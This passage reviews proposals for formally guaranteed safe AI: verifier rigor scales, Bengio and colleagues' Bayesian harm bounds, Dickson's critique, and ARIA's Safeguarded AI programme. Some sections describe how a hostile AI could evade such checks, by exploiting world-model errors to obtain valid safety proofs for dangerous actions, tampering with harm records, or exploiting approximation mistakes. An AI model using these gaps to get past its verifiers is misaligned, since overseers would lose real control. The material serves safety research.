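The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification. The next strongest is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which the true probability cannot exceed if the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of such a bound that approaches the correct value as the verifier does more computing. Such an estimate may still be too low when somebody has to act on it.

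### The scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The three scales are separate, so level 4 on one doesn't correspond to level 4 on another.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
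| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, checked against models that people have made | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI system | A standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic with learned components for some human concepts | Automated attacks guided by the system's outputs |
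| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written rules made of parts that people have audited | Automated attacks that also use the system's internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same search, starting where failures seem likeliest |
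| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider guarantees strong only if the verifier is at level 8 or above. Almost all current safety testing of language models falls at levels 1 to 5. A proof that a program calculates greatest common divisors correctly needs no world model and so reaches level 5 on the first scale, but few of the properties people want from AI systems hold in every possible world.

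A single system can mix levels of rigor. For example, engineers might describe a robot's sensors very rigorously and the people around it much more loosely. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect machines will have to learn models of complicated systems such as the economy.

They think modeling an AI system's surroundings may still be easier than understanding the system itself, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The verifier therefore doesn't need an explanation of how the AI system chooses its actions.

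### The adversary in the definition

The definition mentions no attacker, but a proof that covers all inputs must hold for whichever input an attacker picks. People's behaviour can enter in the same way. Nobody has an accurate and understandable model of a human being, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The verifier then has to confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set:

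max_{h ∈ H} Pr[harm | π, h] ≤ p

Here H is the set of behaviours and p is the permitted risk. Suppose a delivery robot shares a hospital corridor with a visitor, and the chance of a collision is 10⁻⁸ if the visitor waits, 10⁻⁷ if they walk and 10⁻⁵ if they run. The verifier must use 10⁻⁵ even if visitors hardly ever run. The guarantee then holds even if the visitor is trying to cause a collision, provided they have no options outside H.

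The AI system can be an adversary too, because the verifier approves only what meets the specification, regardless of how developers trained the system or what its aims are. In many versions of the proposal, nothing the system produces reaches the outside world without this approval. This covers hostile systems more directly than most of the definitions in earlier sections, including the rules on information flow for agents, which depend on a trusted planning model.

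A small program can check whether a proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people could trust a proof found by an untrusted AI system. But the checker only confirms that the system is safe in the world model. If a dangerous action is safe in the model, a hostile system can take that action and still have a valid proof of safety.

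### How the guarantee depends on the model

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁶ if the world model is right, and we are 99 per cent confident that it is. If the model is wrong, the proof sets no limit, so we have to allow for certain harm:

Pr[harm] ≤ 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The overall bound is about 1 per cent, ten thousand times the figure in the proof. Lowering the proof's figure to 10⁻⁹ would barely change the bound, but raising confidence in the model to 99.9 per cent would lower it to 0.1 per cent. Beyond a certain point, work on the model therefore helps more than work on the proof.

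The actual risk may be much lower than 1 per cent, because many errors in a model are harmless. If a wrong model led to harm only once in 1,000 cases, the total risk would be about one in 90,000. But someone would have to justify that figure without help from the proof. It would also be too low for a system that searches for plans the verifier will approve, because the search may find the model's mistakes.

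Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee should reflect uncertainty about the model. In their simplest example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model then meets it in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step lasts a second, this lower bound is about 92 per cent after a day and 55 per cent after a week.

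For this reason, operators might run a system only for a fixed period and stop it unless it passes verification again. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking during operation for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup controller ready. A self-driving car moving at speed, for example, needs a backup because it can't simply switch its controller off.

### A bound for an unknown true model

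In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to bound the risk without knowing which world model is right. They consider a set of candidate models, one of which is correct. Averaging the models' predictions is dangerous, because the incorrect models may outweigh the correct one. Using the most pessimistic prediction is safe, but a very implausible model could then block every action. They therefore weigh each model's pessimism against its plausibility.

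Their method is Bayesian. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and the evidence raises or lowers it to give a posterior probability. The first rule multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that it predicts, then adopts the prediction of the theory with the largest product. Suppose there are three theories:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
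| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 2% | 0.0018 |
| C | 1% | 60% | 0.0060 |

The average prediction, weighted by plausibility, is 0.87 per cent. The rule selects C, which gives a risk estimate of 60 per cent. If further evidence lowers the plausibility of C to 0.1 per cent and raises that of B to 9.9 per cent, the rule selects B and the estimate falls to 2 per cent, which is still twenty times the true risk if A is correct.

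Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the selected theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. They don't say how many observations are enough, and the proof requires each observation to be an independent draw from the same distribution. An agent's observations rarely meet this condition because its actions affect what it sees next.

A second result drops this condition. It uses two small numbers, α and δ.

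1. Rank the theories from most to least plausible.
2. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a share α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Take the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ this figure is a valid upper bound at every step. With the original numbers in the table, the procedure drops C and gives 2 per cent when α = 0.05, but keeps C and gives 60 per cent when α = 0.005.

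The proof works because evidence generated by the true theory rarely counts heavily against it. Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse of the true theory's posterior to a share price that never rises on average. If such a share had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever rising twentyfold, people could make money on average by buying it and selling if it reached that price, which contradicts the assumption. So the true theory's posterior falls below a twentieth of its prior with probability at most 5 per cent.

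### Caution against usefulness

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features paid. The agent received more for levers with more paying features, with some random variation, but the machine exploded if a single payment was too high. The most rewarding levers were therefore also the most dangerous. The agent assigned equal prior probability to all 1,024 possible lists and made up to 25 pulls per game. A guardrail blocked any lever whose estimated risk exceeded a threshold.

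When α was close to 0, the second rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed similarly to a guardrail that averaged the theories' predictions, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first rule was about as cautious as the second was when α was low.

The theorem applies only when α is small, which makes the guardrail cautious. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95 per cent assurance requires an α below 0.05/1,024, or about one in 20,000. When α is above 1/1,024, the theorem gives no guarantee. A realistic set of theories would be far larger, so the true theory would have a far smaller prior and the guardrail would be even more cautious. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among six open problems.

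The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it isn't among the theories, the overall bound is again at least 1 per cent. A wide set of theories should make such an omission less likely than an error in a single model, so the method reduces the problem. But δ also adds to the total, so an overall bound of one in a million would require a δ no larger than one in a million.

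Another difficulty is that the data may show only whether somebody recorded a harm. While the records are accurate, no evidence can distinguish the theory that predicts harm from the one that predicts recorded harm. If an agent tampers with the records, the evidence will favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the procedure keeps both theories until the first time an agent tampers. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the agent can avoid tampering in the first place.

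The method also needs calculations that nobody can do exactly for large sets of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest that neural networks could approximate these calculations, but ask how to ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit the approximation's mistakes. Those networks would be vulnerable to altered inputs, a weakness that researchers have struggled to remove from image classifiers.

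### Physical systems and people

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that proofs will establish much about the physical world in the near future. Formal verification means proving that a system described by exact rules has a certain property. Dickson points out that we have no proofs that today's drones and DNA synthesisers can't cause harm. Such proofs would be very valuable even without advanced AI, so we should already have examples if they were practical.

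The closest example he finds is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that internal bugs would not make the software fail, but not that the rover would land safely or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

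Biology is much harder to model. Dickson argues that a precise prediction of how a new virus affects people would require simulating the virus and a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting conditions would also be hard to measure. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

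A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that the DNA proposal was narrower than Dickson suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which might only require checking sequences against a list of forbidden ones. But they also describe a "bioengineering agent" that would bound the risk of harmful uses for any sequence. Dickson's objection fails against the synthesisers but seems right about the agent.

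Martinez Suñe replies that Dickson is wrong to describe the aim as a failure rate of zero, because a specification can allow a certain probability of harm. The definition supports this correction, but the main difficulty remains, because a 1 per cent bound on the probability of harm relies on the world model as much as a proof of perfect safety does.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They replied that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that the resulting guarantees would be strong.

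They also argue that an AI system could carry out complicated dangerous plans only if the world were predictable enough to model accurately. This is less convincing, because an attacker needs a model that is accurate about one successful plan, whereas a verifier needs one that is accurate about every plan it approves. The attacker's model could also be a neural network that nobody can audit.

People may be the hardest part of the world to model. In the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by proponents, a critic asks how anyone could produce "a sound overapproximation of human psychology". A model that lets a person do anything would cover everything real people do, but the verifier could then never approve a chatbot's answer, because the model would include a reader who responds to any message with violence. A useful guarantee has to exclude some reactions,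 and justifying the exclusions takes a reliable theory of how people respond to persuasion.

### Specifying harm

Even with a perfect world model, we would still need to define which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a starting definition based on causal models like those in the section on deception. It assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and sets a default value for the situation. An action causes harm if its outcome falls below the default and an alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

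Suppose an AI system prescribes a drug that leaves a patient with an outcome valued at 0.5, when the outcome without the drug would have been 0.7. The system has harmed the patient if the default is 0.6, but not if it is 0.4. The verdict therefore depends on whoever sets the default, and someone must also assign a value to every outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that applying the definition in a complex world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

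Dickson gives misinformation as another example, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Developers could use a simpler measure that usually correlates with harm, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the correlation may break down when a capable system optimises for the measure. Villa and colleagues faced the same difficulty with their test for acceptable answers, but here the test must also cover everything that follows from an answer.

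Proponents reply that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. This is only partly true, because the judge in a debate can assess one answer at a time without defining harm in advance. A formal specification has the advantage that outsiders can read and dispute it before anyone deploys the system.

### Matching the proof to the machine

A proof also has to describe the machine people use. Dickson observes that someone with a proof about a DNA synthesiser can't easily check that the machine in front of them matches the proof, down to the circuits, and has no hidden backdoor. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has even less evidence about the machine running it. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive, continuous inspections.

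Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. They propose starting with simple sensors, chips and memory devices that come with proofs and reveal any tampering, and building larger systems from these. That could answer Dickson's objection for new equipment, though not for the computers that run most AI systems today.

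The two sides agree more about proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues want to train an AI system that works only with a theorem prover (software that checks each step of a formal proof) and so learns little about the outside world. Dickson accepts that AI can help find proofs but doubts that it will soon help as much with world models and specifications. He thinks that by the time a system could do so, it would be too late to protect against that system.

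Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar distinction in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers the biological modelling "wildly past the state of the art" but broadly supports using AI to write verified software. He adds that verified software is no substitute for AI safety work, and that building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

### A place among research priorities

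In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical research in AI safety. The meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), which divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after deployment. In the part on development, verification has its own section, after specification and design. Dalrymple took part, and three of his co-authors, Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, sat on the planning committee.

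The report defines verification broadly, as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification. A well-argued case based on tests could satisfy this definition but would not meet the standard Dalrymple and colleagues set. The report also recommends several layers of defence, so it treats formal guarantees as one line of research among many. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for a portfolio of methods, but they argue that tests will not be enough for the most dangerous systems.

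### The Safeguarded AI programme

According to its *Safeguarded AI*, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million through a programme of the same name. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027.

The programme's original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system's outputs through only if they came with a safety guarantee. One group of teams would build the tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would develop the machine learning, and a third would apply the result to problems such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials. Its leaders hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

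ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. It cancelled that strand in 2025, shortly before applications closed, and put the money into the tools instead. Dalrymple explained the decision in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the programme needed. He had already expected to reject all the applicants.

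ARIA then dropped a second round of funding for "cyber-physical" projects, in which software controls physical processes, and let the first-round projects run to completion. It had meant to demonstrate a safer way of offering AI to users than a general chatbot, assuming that companies might not release dangerous models openly. ARIA now regards that assumption as false. In 2026 Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

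Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second thesis for the programme, appeared in May 2026. It cites faster progress in AI and a lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers as reasons for a change in direction. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by building tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and other designs. Cybersecurity is the first application, and energy systems, medical devices and other physical applications are still planned for later. The thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check scientific models, such as those of the climate, for consistency instead of correctness.

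Software suits the approach because its rules are exact and its specifications can be narrow. HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, also provided evidence that verified software withstands attack. Attackers tried for a long time to break systems with formally verified components, including a manned helicopter, but failed to breach those components. Proofs have historically needed far more work as systems grow, but Ammann expects AI to reduce that work.

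Several difficulties from the debate reappear in the second thesis. Ammann writes that as machines do more of the proving, trust will rest on the specifications and assumptions, so people must audit these carefully. The thesis also lists an open challenge, which is to show outsiders that a proof is about the system in question and not some other system. Dickson made this point about the synthesiser.

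The funded projects have so far produced mainly groundwork. The theory teams were to define languages for world models, specifications and proofs, and the intended result was a dissertation-length definition. The application project that ARIA highlights, SAILS, studies pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with industrial partners. ARIA's account of the project includes no AI system with a proved limit on harm.

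ARIA ended the machine-learning strand before choosing a team for the main work, and dropped the second round of physical projects before inviting proposals. Neither decision followed a failed attempt, so this narrowing isn't evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible. The leaders' stated reason was speed. Dalrymple told ARIA that the programme had to make an impact sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. Still, the programme has moved to the area where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds thought verification could work, and their doubts about biology and human behaviour remain untested.

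The adversary has also changed. The gatekeeper was meant to protect people from the AI system whose outputs it checked. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control from outsiders, including those who use AI. The firewall would make some attacks by a hostile AI system harder, but it wouldn't place any general limit on the harm such a system could do.

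ARIA invited its first proposals for cybersecurity in May 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a further call, which opened in September. Teams must state their threat models and assumptions, and a central partner will try to break each system they verify. If an attack succeeds even though the proof is valid, the attackers will have found something the specification or the model left out.
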